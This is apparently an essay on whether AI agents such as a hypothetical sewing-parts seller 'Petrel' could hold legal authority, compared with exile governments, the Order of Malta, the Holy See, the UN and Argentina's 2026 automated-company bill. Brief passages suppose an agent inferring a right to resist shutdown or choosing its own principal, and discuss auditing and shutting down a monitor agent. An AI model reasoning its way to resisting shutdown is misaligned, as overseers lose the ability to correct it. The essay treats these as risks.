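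After the United States captured Maduro in January 2026, his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. Britain's foreign secretary told MPs that the aim of a democratic transition was guiding Britain's approach to recognition, according to City AM's *Future of Bank of England's Venezuelan gold back in spotlight*. In June, two earthquakes killed more than 6,300 people and made the need for money urgent. In August, Rodríguez's government and part of the opposition agreed to seek the 31 tonnes of gold at the Bank of England together and spend the proceeds on the victims, as MercoPress reported in *Gobierno y oposición de Venezuela acuerdan renovar el Supremo* (2026). On 7 December they named Venezuela's central bank the only legitimate authority over the gold and said they had notified the British court, according to La Verdad's *Chavismo y oposición aprueban que el BCV disponga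 del oro retenido* (2026). Britain replied that it could not intervene and referred both camps to the courts, as Martinez (2026) reports in *UK Leaves Venezuela Gold Fight to Courts*.

The agreement matters because the opposition negotiators seem to have given up the rival board. If everyone with a claim to represent the bank agrees on who does, the judges may have nothing left to decide. The agreement's wording would not settle the case by itself, because each board already claimed to be the central bank.

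### Whom does an agent represent?

All of these people had standing because they acted for somebody else. Nobody thought the Norwegian ministers in London were a sovereign entity in their own right. If the comparison with AI agents is fair, an agent that claims authority has to name the person or body it acts for, and its own abilities do not support the claim.

Petrel acts for the engineer. But suppose she had put the business into a small Portuguese company, and the company had deployed Petrel. She gets tired of the paperwork and has the company wound up. The liquidator pays the debts he knows about, and the registrar deletes the company. Nobody remembers the wallet or the prepaid cloud account. A week later Petrel orders three hundred bobbin cases from the workshop in Turkey.

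In ordinary agency law, an agent is a person authorised to act for another, the principal, and that authority ends when the principal ceases to exist. A human manager who placed that order would be acting for nobody, because the company no longer exists. In English law he might have to compensate the workshop himself, even if he had not heard about the winding-up. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), solicitors who went on defending a case after their client had become insane had to pay the other side's costs, although they did not know of his condition. Petrel is not a legal person, so it cannot be an agent in the legal sense or be made to compensate the workshop.

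The wallet does not become Petrel's either. Under Portuguese law, assets that turn up after a liquidation go to the company's former members, so the engineer would own the money again. In Britain, the money would go to the Crown.

The law on exile governments gives the same result here. A company that has left the register is like Albania in 1943, in that nobody can represent it because there is nothing to represent. The two bodies of law differ when the principal still exists but cannot give instructions. Agency law traditionally ends the agent's authority, as it did in the solicitors' case. A person who wants somebody to go on acting for them after they lose mental capacity has to arrange it in advance, in England through a lasting power of attorney, which a court can supervise. Norway made no such arrangement before April 1940, yet its government's authority continued. The likely reason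 is that a court can appoint a guardian for a person who loses capacity, whereas an occupied country would get only a guardian chosen by the occupier.

An agent could face a nominee of this kind. If the company were still on the register, a fraudster could file forged papers naming himself its director and tell Petrel to empty the wallet into his account. Petrel would be right to refuse, as the Norwegian captains were. But letting Petrel pick the rightful director itself would be dangerous, because an agent with that power could choose the master who suited it. When the two Venezuelan boards gave the Bank of England rival instructions, it kept the gold while the courts worked out whose instructions counted, and an agent in that position should do the same.

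### The case for authority without control

Allies signed treaties with Poland's ministers in London, who controlled no Polish territory, and American officials honoured the Baltic diplomats' passports for 51 years although those diplomats had no government behind them. If legal authority can survive a total loss of physical control, an agent's authority could survive the loss of its servers, its keys or every human who pays attention to it. Suppose a statute had made Petrel the manager of a registered company, and a thief copied its keys and took the wallet. A version of Petrel restored from a backup, with no money and no customers, would still be the lawful manager, and a court in Toronto could prefer it to the copy that held the funds.

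This is right about control, but the same reasoning counts against anyone who holds power without authority, as it did with Rhodesia. Holding the only keys gives Petrel no more authority over the money than the collaborators in Oslo had over the Norwegian fleet.

There is no source of authority in these cases for an AI agent that never had any. The governments that fled to London had governed before they left, and the groups that formed abroad had to show that they had a people's support. Their authority also depended on others continuing to accept it. The Polish government in exile was otherwise unchanged when Britain withdrew recognition on 5 July 1945, but it could no longer act for Poland there.

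The Baltic legations remain the best precedent for an agent whose principal has gone silent, and they suggest narrow powers. Such an agent could keep the records and the money safe until someone entitled to them appeared. The French Civil Code has a similar rule for human agents. If the principal dies and delay would be dangerous, they must finish what they had already begun. Under a rule like that, Petrel could ship the parts that repair shops had already paid for but could not order the bobbin cases.

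## The Order of Malta and the Holy See: sovereign entities that are not states

A government in exile acts for a state that it hopes to get back. The Order of Malta was in much the same position after it lost the island in 1798, but it gave up its claim long ago and now has diplomatic relations with the country of Malta. It acts for itself, and the governments that recognise it treat it almost as an equal. Lawyers call such a body a non-state sovereign entity. The only other example usually given is the Holy See, the Pope's office as head of the Catholic Church, which had no territory between 1870 and 1929. Petrel cannot be a state, so this category looks more promising for it.

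### From Malta to Rome

The Order began as a hospital for pilgrims in Jerusalem, and Pope Paschal II approved it as a self-governing religious order in 1113. It later took up arms, ruled Rhodes from 1310 to 1523 and received Malta in 1530 from the Emperor Charles V, on condition that it stayed neutral in wars between Christian rulers. In June 1798 Napoleon took Malta within days. Cox notes in *The Acquisition of Sovereignty by Quasi-States* that the Order signed away its sovereignty over the islands in the surrender of 12 June.

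Some of the knights fled to St Petersburg, where they elected Tsar Paul I as Grand Master, although he was not a Catholic and the Pope never confirmed him. Britain promised in 1802 to return Malta to the Order but kept it, and the Congress of Vienna confirmed British rule. In 1806 the King of Sweden offered the Order the Baltic island of Gotland in return for a yearly tribute, and the Order declined. Theutenberg (2003), in *The Holy See, the Order of Malta and International Law*, takes the offer as Swedish recognition that the Order was still sovereign. Theutenberg became one of the Order's ambassadors, so he is not a neutral source. The offer could equally show that the king thought a sovereign needed territory.

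The Order settled in Rome in 1834 and was led by lieutenants, without a full Grand Master, between 1805 and 1879. It maintained relations with a few governments throughout. According to Cox, only five countries recognized it diplomatically in the 1950s, compared with 30 in 1962 and 82 in 1999. The tradition is old, as its supporters say, but most of its present network dates from the last seventy years.

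Ivanov's *Mission of the Order of Malta as a Subject of International Law* (2014) compares the Order with the Teutonic Order, which also came out of the Crusades and ruled territory. In 1805 the Treaty of Pressburg gave the Teutonic Grand Master's lands and rights to the Austrian imperial family, ending that order's sovereignty. Tsar Paul could have similarly absorbed the Order of Malta, but he defended its independence. Cox adds that governments had reason to wait, because the Order had gone without land from 1523 to 1530 and then recovered. When hope of regaining land faded, its hospitals and relief work became governments' main reason for dealing with it.

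### The Order's position today

In September 2026 the Order of Malta's *L'Ordre de Malte étend son réseau diplomatique* (2026) gave the number of countries that have diplomatic relations with the Order as 118. An earlier list of 115, in the Order's *Bilateral relations*, includes Germany, Italy, Kenya and Ukraine but not the United States or Japan. Britain, France, Canada and Belgium are on a separate list of countries with only "official relations". Full relations can have practical effects. For example, Ivanov reports that Russia includes the Order's mission in its list of foreign states whose missions buy goods free of value-added tax.

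The Order has been an observer at the UN General Assembly since 1994. The UN classes it among the "other entities", with the International Committee of the Red Cross and the International Olympic Committee, while the Holy See is an observer state. Observers may attend and speak but cannot vote.

In Rome the Order has a palace on the Via Condotti and a villa on the Aventine Hill. Both have extraterritorial status, so Italian officials treat them much like embassies, but Cox stresses that this does not make them the Order's territory. The Order's roughly 13,000 members remain citizens of their own countries. Only 39 of them had taken religious vows in 2023, and only three senior officers count as the Order's citizens. The Order issues passports, but not every country accepts them. New Zealand's foreign ministry told Cox that they fell outside its passport law because they could not establish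 the holder's nationality. About 50,000 medical staff and 100,000 volunteers carry out the Order's relief work in some 120 countries.

### How sovereign is it?

Italian courts have been the most generous to the Order. In 1935 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for ordinary cases, reasoned that external sovereignty means independence from other states. The Order therefore had only to show that it was autonomous from Italy, which did not require territory. But the court also said that such bodies have "a limited capacity of acting internationally", confined to their own functions. In 1974 the same court treated the Order as equal to a foreign state that Italy recognises, but only for activities that serve the Order's public purposes.

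The Vatican took a narrower view of the Order's sovereignty. In December 1951 Pope Pius XII appointed five cardinals to decide the Order's status, and they ruled unanimously in January 1953. They found that it was sovereign to the extent that it had certain rights that international law associates with sovereignty, and that the Holy See and a number of states had recognised these rights. It did not have all the powers of a sovereign state. As a religious order it depended on the Holy See, and its sovereignty existed to support its religious and charitable work. Lawyers call this functional sovereignty, meaning independence only as far as a task requires. Cox thinks that by sovereignty the cardinals meant little more than international legal personality.

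Governments and scholars disagree about whether to call the Order sovereign or a state. San Marino treated it as a sovereign state in a 1935 treaty. The US State Department's lawyers wrote in 1959 that the United States did not recognise it as a state. Heraldica's *The Sovereignty of the Order of Malta*, an unfinished survey of the literature, finds that many prominent treatises reject its sovereignty or take no position. The Order itself does not claim to be a state. Its constitution calls it a subject of international law that "exercises sovereign functions". Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to call the Order's rights, which hardly anyone disputes in the countries that recognise it.

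### The Pope's hold over the Order

The stronger objection is that the Order answers to the Pope. Rouleau-Dick describes the Polish lawyer Karol Karski's argument that a body whose constitution needs outside approval cannot call itself sovereign. Karski points out that the five cardinals could have ended the Order by deciding to dissolve it. The Order tried to answer such criticism in 1997 by amending its constitution. Until then the Pope had to approve each new Grand Master. Theutenberg explains that after the amendment the person elected only had to inform him.

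Rouleau-Dick answers Karski by comparing the Order to Canada. Until 1982, only the British Parliament could amend the main parts of the Canadian constitution, and in theory it could have abolished the country, yet nobody doubted that Canada was a state. He also notes that the Holy See had not blocked the election of a Grand Master since the 1950s.

Events have weakened this reply. In January 2017 Pope Francis made the Grand Master, Matthew Festing, resign, and reinstated the Grand Chancellor whom Festing had removed. On 3 September 2022 he went much further, imposing a new constitution on the Order and appointing a provisional Sovereign Council, which is the Order's government. Four months later the Order's assembly elected ten of his thirteen appointees. The Pope acted on his own authority, whereas the British Parliament had long changed Canada's constitution only when Canadians asked. The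 Order would fail Anzilotti's test of independence if the Holy See counted as a state.

Governments did not seem to mind that the Pope rewrote the Order's constitution. The Order had diplomatic relations with 110 states when Rouleau-Dick counted, before the new constitution, and now has them with 118. So states do not require the Order to be as independent as they would require a new state to be. One likely reason is that the Pope is not a rival power with an army or a trade policy. If the Italian government had rewritten the constitution, foreign ministries would probably have begun to see the Order's ambassadors as Italian officials.

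So although a developer's power to correct an AI agent would defeat a claim to statehood, it might be tolerable in a sovereign entity that is not a state, depending on who holds that power. Petrel's model belongs to an American company that must obey American courts, and a foreign ministry could reasonably treat that as indirect control by a state.

### The Holy See without land, 1870 to 1929

On 20 September 1870 Italian troops entered Rome and ended the Papal States, which popes had ruled since the eighth century. The following year Italy's parliament passed a statute that gave the Pope the honours of a sovereign, free contact with foreign governments and a yearly income. Pius IX refused it because a parliament could withdraw a status it had granted. He and his successors stayed inside the Vatican for almost sixty years. A legislature could likewise withdraw legal personality it had granted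 to an AI agent, and the agent, unlike the Pope, could hardly count on foreign diplomats to defend it.

Other states went on sending ambassadors to the Pope. The Holy See concluded agreements with governments and helped settle their disputes, including one between Germany and Spain over the Caroline Islands in 1885. But Italy kept it out of the Hague peace conference of 1899. Theutenberg regards the Holy See of those years as a state entity without territory, and argues that other governments' conduct made up for the missing land.

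Allen and Prost, in *Ceci n'est pas un État*, reject this description. They cite an Italian ruling, reported in 1937, that the Holy See could not have been a state before 1929 because it had no territory. They also follow Crawford in holding that, even when popes governed central Italy, the Papal States and the Holy See that governed them were different kinds of legal person. That would explain why the Holy See survived the loss of the land, since only the Papal States had depended on having territory.

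On 11 February 1929 the Lateran Treaty between Italy and the Holy See created Vatican City, a state of 44 hectares. Theutenberg points out that the Holy See must already have had legal personality in international law to sign the treaty. This does not prove that it was a state, because international organisations sign treaties too. Vatican City and the Holy See still have separate roles. Rouleau-Dick quotes a list in which Vatican City belongs to the Universal Postal Union and the Holy See to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Foreign ambassadors are accredited to the Holy See.

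The German jurist Julius Hatschek, whom Cox quotes, argued that international law has to make the Pope independent even if he has no state, because no state should be able to control the head of a worldwide church. His argument explains why Catholic governments wanted an independent Pope, but not why the law gave the heads of other worldwide religions nothing similar. That difference is hard to explain without the thousand years in which popes had been rulers.

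### A model for Tuvalu?

Several writers on island states have cited the Order and the Holy See as evidence that a state can exist without land. Rosemary Rayfuse called the Order the most famous example of a deterritorialised state, and Maxine Burkett cited both as alternative forms of the state. Allen and Prost reply that neither was a state while it lacked land, so there is no true precedent for a landless state. The two bodies show only that an entity that is not a state can have some of a state's rights.

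They also work out what an island country would lose if it took this route. Islanders without a second citizenship would become stateless, and the country would probably lose its sea zones, as it would if the state simply ended. The government could no longer bring claims for its people against other states. The country would exchange its UN seat for observer status and lose access to most international courts. Every state can make treaties, but any other body can do so only as far as its partners accept. Even the country's existing treaties would continue only if the other parties were willing.

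Rouleau-Dick agrees that the change would be a downgrade but recommends it as a fallback in case other states refuse to accept a country without land. He proposes that the government set up a separate body while its statehood is still secure. The body would have its own name and a stated mission, such as protecting the islanders' rights and culture, and would exist alongside the state as the Holy See does alongside Vatican City. If other states later disputed the country's statehood, the body would already have its own diplomatic relations and agreements. He thinks this requires little active help from foreign governments, and that a host country would be less nervous about a body that claims no territory.

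The plan is a sensible way to keep a voice for the islanders. Rouleau-Dick expects the new body to retain memberships in international organisations too, but Allen and Prost are more convincing on this point, because the UN Charter reserves UN membership for states. The plan also carries a tactical risk, because opponents could argue that a government openly preparing for life after statehood doubts its own claim. The UN Declaration on Sea Level Rise has made a fallback less necessary, though its presumption of continued statehood can still fail.

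### What holds the status up

Comparison with similar bodies, drawn from Cox, Ivanov and Rouleau-Dick, suggests that neither the Order's charitable mission nor its former rule over Malta is enough to explain its status. These are the reasons people usually give.

| Body | Work across borders | Former rule over territory | Treatment by states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of Malta | Medical and relief work | Rhodes, then Malta until 1798 | Diplomatic relations with 118 states |
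| Holy See, 1870 to 1929 | Leads a worldwide church | Papal States until 1870 | Diplomatic relations with many states |
| Teutonic Order | Religious and charitable work | Prussia, and other lands later | No sovereign status since 1805, on Ivanov's account |
| Jesuits | Missions and schools | Ran missions in Paraguay under nominal Spanish sovereignty | Never recognised as sovereign |
| Red Cross committee | Relief in war | None | UN observer, with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions |

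Scholars still argue over how much the islands mattered. The Austrian jurist Arthur Breycha-Vauthier thought they were incidental, since the Order was an independent international brotherhood before it had any land and remained one after losing it. He thought it would lose its status if it gave up its humanitarian work. Cox thinks the Order became an international person only by ruling territory, and points out that the Templars never became one. Rouleau-Dick combines the two explanations. In his account, a state that loses its land leaves a residue of sovereignty, and the Order has kept as much of it as its mission requires. He suggests that governments accept this partly as a favour to a former fellow sovereign, and partly because it sets almost no precedent, since hardly any other charity has ruled territory.

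The Italian courts have enforced that limit. In 1978 the Court of Cassation rejected a claim by a body called the Order of Santa Maria Gloriosa to a similar status and the tax exemption that went with it.

The Order's legal standing probably rests mainly on the consent of states, and its mission and history explain why they gave it. Ivanov comes close to this view. He applies the declaratory theory to the Order while it had land and the constitutive theory afterwards, when it had to win acceptance from one government after another. He also argues that legal doctrine cannot stop states from recognising an entity just because it fits no existing category. If so, a government could exchange ambassadors with an AI agent now, and every other government would be free to ignore the agent. The agent would still have to give governments a reason to recognise it.

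The Order's legal standing was supported by how states treated it, and Petrel's thousands of business letters are not practice of that kind. A Hungarian court accepted in 1943 that the Order's envoys were diplomats, but a customs officer in Mombasa who accepts Petrel's form treats it as the engineer's paperwork. The Order also kept going when almost nobody was paying attention, because its members chose lieutenants who ran it for 74 years. Petrel would stop within weeks if its cloud account ran out of money.

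Petrel also lacks a mission of the right kind. Repair shops value its bobbin cases, but no government needs it to be independent in order to get them. An agent that sent ambulances to earthquake zones would have a stronger claim, though today a relief organisation would run it and would have whatever legal status the work required. An AI agent also cannot rely on former rule over territory. If Tuvalu's government set up a separate body on Rouleau-Dick's plan and had an AI system manage it, any remaining sovereignty would belong to that body, not to the AI system.

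The Order has sovereign rights with three citizens, so a population cannot be essential. Its status also exists largely for the sake of patients and refugees who do not belong to it, so its beneficiaries need not be its members. Both points seem to help the case for agents, but everyone who acts for the Order is a human being with legal capacity. A host country can expel an ambassador who misbehaves, and the Order's members can elect a new Grand Master. An agent could employ a human envoy only if some legal system already allowed it to employ people. If Petrel itself were the envoy, expelling it would have little effect, since it could go on writing to the same officials from a server abroad.

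### A neutral monitor

Suppose six coastal states agree to limit squid fishing in a disputed sea, but none trusts the others' inspectors. They appoint an agent built like Petrel, but with a better mission, to read satellite tracks and landing records and publish each month which fleets have broken the quota. Hatschek's argument about the Pope applies quite well here. The findings are useful only if no party controls the agent, so the treaty would have to stop the six governments from seizing its servers, altering its records or putting pressure on the company that owns its model.

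The six states could, however, protect their monitor's work without giving the monitor legal status, by treating it as equipment belonging to a joint commission. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts cameras and seals in nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. A government that tampers with a camera breaks its agreement with the agency, even though the camera has no rights.

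Governments might still prefer to give rights to the agent itself, perhaps because they could not agree on who should sit on the commission. On Portmann's formal conception, the agent would then be an international person for the purpose of those rights. Its position would be closer to the Red Cross committee's than to the Order's. For Rouleau-Dick, the crucial difference is that the Order defined its own mission, while the committee's mandate comes from treaties that states made and can change. Governments would probably insist on such a mandate for an agent, and they would be right to, because it would be very hard to correct an agent that chose its own purpose and kept its status whatever they decided.

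The monitor could still be supervised. The Order's dealings with the Pope suggest that states can accept an entity under outside control if the controller is not their competitor. The six governments could let a panel from countries that do not fish in the area audit the monitor, correct its errors and shut it down.

Even a very good monitor would lack several advantages that the Order gets from its past. The Order's history is hard to imitate, but developers can copy a successful monitor overnight, so there could soon be hundreds of claimants if monitoring alone earned sovereign status. The Order also had hospitals and members to fall back on after it lost its army and its island, whereas a monitor whose treaty lapsed would have nothing left to do.

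An AI agent's neutrality would also be harder to believe in than the Order's, which governments can judge by its conduct in many wars. Even so, the Order's long record does not guarantee that states will use its services. The Order offers to mediate between states, and its constitution lets its courts arbitrate disputes between them if they ask. Ivanov recommends that states use these courts but gives no example of any that have.

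An agent could build up a record of its own. The Order's network grew from five states to 118 in about seventy years, so acceptance like the Order's does not necessarily take nine centuries, though the Order started with an old claim that governments could revive. For the squid monitor, a promising sign would be governments outside the treaty choosing to cite its findings. Those governments would also need to know that the agent they had come to trust was still making the findings. If its developer replaced the model every year, a decade of accurate reports would be weak evidence that the next one was accurate.

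## International organisations and AI-run companies: personality by grant

The Order of Malta kept its legal standing because one government after another agreed to deal with it. States can also create a legal person by treaty or statute, usually for a stated task. International organisations and companies get their legal personality this way. An AI agent has no old claim for governments to revive, so a grant is its most likely route to legal status.

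### How the United Nations became a legal person

On 17 September 1948, members of the Zionist militant group Lehi shot dead Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine, and a French colonel, André Sérot, in Jerusalem. The UN wanted compensation from Israel, but it was unclear whether an organisation could bring a claim against a state. The UN Charter gives the organisation legal capacity in its members' legal systems but does not mention international personality. The General Assembly therefore asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could claim for its own loss and for the victims'.

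The Court answered on 11 April 1949 in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations*. Its reasoning went as follows:

1. The Court looked at what the members had set the UN up to do. They had given it permanent organs and responsibility for international peace, had promised to assist it, and had bound themselves to carry out the Security Council's decisions.
2. The UN could not do this work without international personality, so its founders must have intended it to have some. The judges added that this did not make it a state.
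3. Being an international person did not settle which rights the UN had, so the Court asked what its work required. A claim that needed joint action by 58 foreign ministries would be unworkable. The UN could therefore claim for its own loss, and on this the judges were unanimous.
4. Compensation for the victims was harder, because by tradition only a person's own state can claim for them. The Court reasoned that UN staff who rely on their home government for protection may not be independent of it. The UN therefore had to be able to protect them itself, and the power to do so was implied in its duties. Four judges dissented.
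5. Israel had not yet joined the UN. The Court held that fifty states, the vast majority of those then existing, could create an organisation with "objective international personality", which non-members had to accept as well.

Israel paid the UN 54,628 dollars the following year.

The last step has the weakest support, since the Court relied on little more than the number of founders. Smaller groups of states have not been able to count on non-members to recognise their organisations. The Soviet Union declined for three decades to recognise the European Economic Community, which began with six members, and established official relations only in 1988. Likewise, the six governments that appointed a squid monitor could make it a legal person among themselves, but a seventh could ignore that status.

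The method in the third and fourth steps, which lawyers call implied powers, is also open to abuse. Suppose a statute created a legal person to keep old sewing machines running, put Petrel in charge of it, and did not say whether it could own anything. By the Court's reasoning, the legal person could buy and own spare parts, because it could not do its job otherwise. But Petrel also cannot do that job while it is switched off, and an agent that worked out its own powers this way might conclude that it was entitled to resist a shutdown. A court would not go that far, because it would also ask what the legislature intended. The American judge Green Hackworth, who dissented on the fourth step, wanted a stricter rule under which a court may imply a power only if it is needed to use one that the founders expressly granted. His rule may have been too narrow for the UN, but it suits an agent that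 will usually act before any court has looked at its mandate.

### Only the powers the purpose needs

In 1993 the World Health Organization, the UN's health agency, asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. On 8 July 1996 the Court declined to answer, by eleven votes to three. It accepted that the agency may study what nuclear weapons do to people and help countries prepare. But it reasoned that those effects are the same whether or not the use is lawful, so the agency did not need an answer to do its work.

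The Court called this the principle of speciality. States create an organisation to promote particular common interests, and its powers extend only as far as those interests require. A state does not need a purpose to justify its powers. On the same day, the Court did answer a very similar question from the General Assembly, which may discuss almost anything within the scope of the Charter.

Company law used to have a comparable rule. In *Ashbury Railway Carriage v Riche* (1875), the House of Lords held that a company formed to make railway carriages could not finance building a railway in Belgium. The contract was void even if every shareholder had approved it. This was hard on the Belgian contractor, and Britain has since dropped the rule for people who deal with a company in good faith.

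Speciality is attractive for AI agents because software that sells sewing-machine parts today could be trading currencies tomorrow. But the workshop in Turkey should not lose its money because Petrel exceeded limits the workshop could not see. A legislature could avoid this unfairness by building the limits into the payment system, so that a forbidden payment fails before anyone relies on it.

### A private body with an international mandate

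States can also grant legal personality to bodies they did not found. Five citizens of Geneva started the International Committee of the Red Cross in 1863. It is still a private association under Swiss law, and its governing members are all Swiss. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 give it rights of its own, including the right to visit prisoners of war, and in 1993 Switzerland formally recognised its international legal personality. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the Committee could stop a former employee from testifying about what he had seen while working for it.

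The International Committee of the Red Cross is therefore a legal person under both one country's law and international law, for different purposes. An AI-run company could in principle have the same double status. But the Committee had been working in wars for more than eighty years before states wrote the 1949 Geneva Conventions, and it holds its rights because governments want someone neutral to inspect their enemies' prison camps.

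### One state's grant in another state's courts

Most legal persons need only for courts in other countries to accept that they exist, which is more modest than international personality. *Arab Monetary Fund v Hashim* (1991) shows how this can work for an entity whose status is in doubt.

Arab governments created the Arab Monetary Fund by treaty in 1976, with headquarters in Abu Dhabi. The Fund later sued its former head, Jawad Hashim, in London, accusing him of taking tens of millions of dollars. He replied that the Fund did not exist in English law. Britain had not joined the treaty, and English courts do not give effect to treaties that Parliament has not made part of English law. The Court of Appeal agreed.

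The House of Lords reversed that decision by four votes to one. Lord Templeman relied on a domestic decree by which the United Arab Emirates had given the Fund legal personality. English courts have long accepted companies that a foreign state has created, so they could accept the Fund in the same way. The treaty between some twenty governments did not itself make the Fund a person in England.

The Foreign Corporations Act 1991 made recognition of foreign companies easier still. A company registered in a territory that Britain does not recognise as a state can exist in British law if the territory has a settled court system. A Taiwanese company can therefore sue in London without the court deciding whether Taiwan is a state.

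The ruling leaves unclear whether there would be one Fund or several if several member states had each passed such a decree. Under company law there would be several, because each registration creates a separate company. If the engineer registered Petrel's business in both Argentina and Delaware, there would be two companies run by one agent, and a supplier would need to know which company had placed an order.

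### Argentina's bill

At the end of May 2026, Argentine President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the company law of 1972. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026), the bill's centrepiece is the "non-human corporation", which AI agents or robots would operate and which would not need human shareholders.

Article 14 of Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), a draft dated 28 May, defines an "automated company" as one that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no staff for its ordinary operation. Any type of company can be automated if its articles of association say so and its name includes the word "Automatizada". The company pays from its own assets for harm that its systems cause. Under Article 1, one or more persons must still set it up and contribute to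 it. These can be other companies, so an automated company could have no human shareholder of its own.

In this scheme the company is the legal person, and the AI agent remains something the company uses. Daniel Vítolo, a former head of Argentina's companies regulator, made this point in Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026), saying that AI was not yet a subject of law in Argentina and that the media had overstated what the bill contained. He would go further than the bill and give AI legal personality in order to regulate it.

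The draft has separate rules for a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. This is a body that runs partly or wholly by rules written into software, often on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. Its members usually hold digital tokens instead of shares. The draft would make the DAO a type of company. One or more human beings must represent it and bind it in any act that requires a human. Its founding document must identify the software, and the company must register any replacement within 30 days. Liability is divided like this:

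| Who | Answers for |
|---|---|
| The DAO | Its debts and the harm it causes, including what the software does automatically, up to the value of its assets |
| Human representative | Harm from their own deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of powers, or breach of the law, the articles or their instructions |
| Promoter, the person who sets the DAO up | Debts of forming and registering it, without limit, until it is registered |

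The promoter's unlimited liability for the debts of the company's formation ends when the registered company takes them over. A repair shop that received faulty parts two years later would have no claim against the promoter on this ground. The liability is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, although Stanciuc emphasised it as a sign of how much the plan still depends on people.

Some of the draft's rules are useful for an entity without a physical base. A company needs no office if it registers an electronic address where legal notices count as delivered and names the court district to which it submits. A claimant would then know where to sue it, whatever servers it was using. The draft also specifies what ends a DAO, for example if its main software can never run again. No treaty contains a comparable clause for a state that loses its land.

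The draft is weaker at limiting companies' purposes and supervising them. A company whose articles name no purpose may do anything lawful, which is the opposite of the speciality principle. Without a court order, officials may not inspect parts of a DAO's software that are trade secrets or protected by intellectual property law. This could slow efforts to find out why a company had begun to behave strangely.

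### Critics and a partial retreat

Experts interviewed for EFE's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called the bill an unprecedented leap into the void that would make Argentina a laboratory of artificial impunity. The historian Yuval Noah Harari also warned against it (Gestión, *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica*, 2026). Objections in the Senate concerned liability, state supervision, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, 2026). Daniel Bensusán, vice-chair of the committee examining the bill, said that nobody would be answerable if an AI-run company did harm (La Arena, *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA*, 2026).

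Bensusán's objection is fair in practice, though not literally correct, because the company would be liable but could have almost nothing to pay with. Article 14 requires neither insurance nor a deposit, and the draft's section on the simplified company, the easiest type to set up, specifies no minimum capital. Courts could disregard the company's separate personality where someone used it to break the law or defeat other people's rights, even without proof of intent to defraud, but that helps only if somebody behind the company has money.

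Milei replied in a *Financial Times* article written with his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger. According to PYMNTS's summary, he argued that AI systems acting on their own judgment in unpredictable conditions cannot exist without limited liability. He compared the reform to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602 and credited limited liability with making the Industrial Revolution possible. He also cited *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), in which a federal court in California found that a DAO could be a general partnership, whose members are personally liable for its debts. The owners who ultimately benefit from a company would still have to disclose their identities.

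He has a point about DAOs, because people who buy a few tokens rarely expect to answer for everyone's losses. The general argument is less convincing. If nobody can predict what an agent will do, investors have a reason to want limited liability, but customers and bystanders have an equally good reason to want somebody solvent to be liable. Limited liability moves the risk from investors to the people the agent harms, and the draft does little to compensate them. Sturzenegger told senators in June that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). There is little evidence either way, since hardly any such companies exist.

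El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that in August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, promised a stricter text under which a human or a legal person would have to take responsibility for each automated company. Each company's management would include at least one legal person competent to control the automated systems. El Día concludes that fully automated companies are now ruled out. That depends on the final wording, because a legal person can be another company. If the responsible company could itself be automated, the engineer could meet the requirement by registering a second company and letting Petrel run that too.

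At the end of August, Bullrich was still negotiating changes to win votes (Beraza, 2026, *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*). A separate bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados, also covers automated companies and DAOs, and its title, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, refers to human responsibility.

The government's company bill has not become law. Congress is meeting in an extraordinary session in December 2026 and may consider only what the president puts before it. The bill is not among the eleven items listed in Política Argentina's *Javier Milei oficializó la convocatoria a sesiones extraordinarias en el Congreso* (2026). Unless he adds it, Congress cannot return to it before the ordinary session opens in March 2027.

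### A company that software can already run

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2014 that software could control a legal person, without being one itself, under existing law. Many US states let the founders of a limited liability company (LLC) organise it almost however they like. In Bayern's method, a person forms an LLC with herself as its only member, adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain piece of software decides, and then resigns, leaving the company with no members. The model statute that many states have copied dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change.

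Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on AI regulation, replied that courts would not read the statutes to produce a result their drafters had never considered. Lynn LoPucki, a specialist in company law, accepted that such companies were possible and was alarmed by it. He argued that criminals would find them useful, and that states would be slow to forbid them because states compete for companies' registration fees.

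Scherer is probably right about how a judge would react to a company with no members. But a determined person can get nearly the same result, with no doubt about its legality, by staying on as the sole member and never looking at the business. The engineer in Lisbon has already stopped looking at the business. Bullrich's proposed rule would close this gap only if the responsible person had a duty to supervise the agent.

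### American laws against AI personhood

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah are among the states that have ruled out AI personhood. Idaho's 2022 law also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", which suggests that legislators were thinking at least as much about laws giving rivers legal rights as about software. In 2023 North Dakota changed its general definition of a person to exclude AI but kept organisations in it. Utah's 2024 statute bars public bodies from granting legal personhood to an AI system or recognising it.

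None of these laws seems to prevent what Bayern described. An LLC is an organisation, and the states continue to treat it as a person whoever or whatever makes its decisions. Delaware's draft law on AI-managed companies could coexist with a ban on AI personhood.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, is aimed more directly at companies. It would declare AI systems non-sentient, deny them personhood, and stop them from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. It would still allow a human director to approve everything the software suggests. To keep people in charge, a legislature would have to regulate what directors do as well as who can serve, and courts find directors' conduct much harder to check.

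### Petrel incorporated in Buenos Aires

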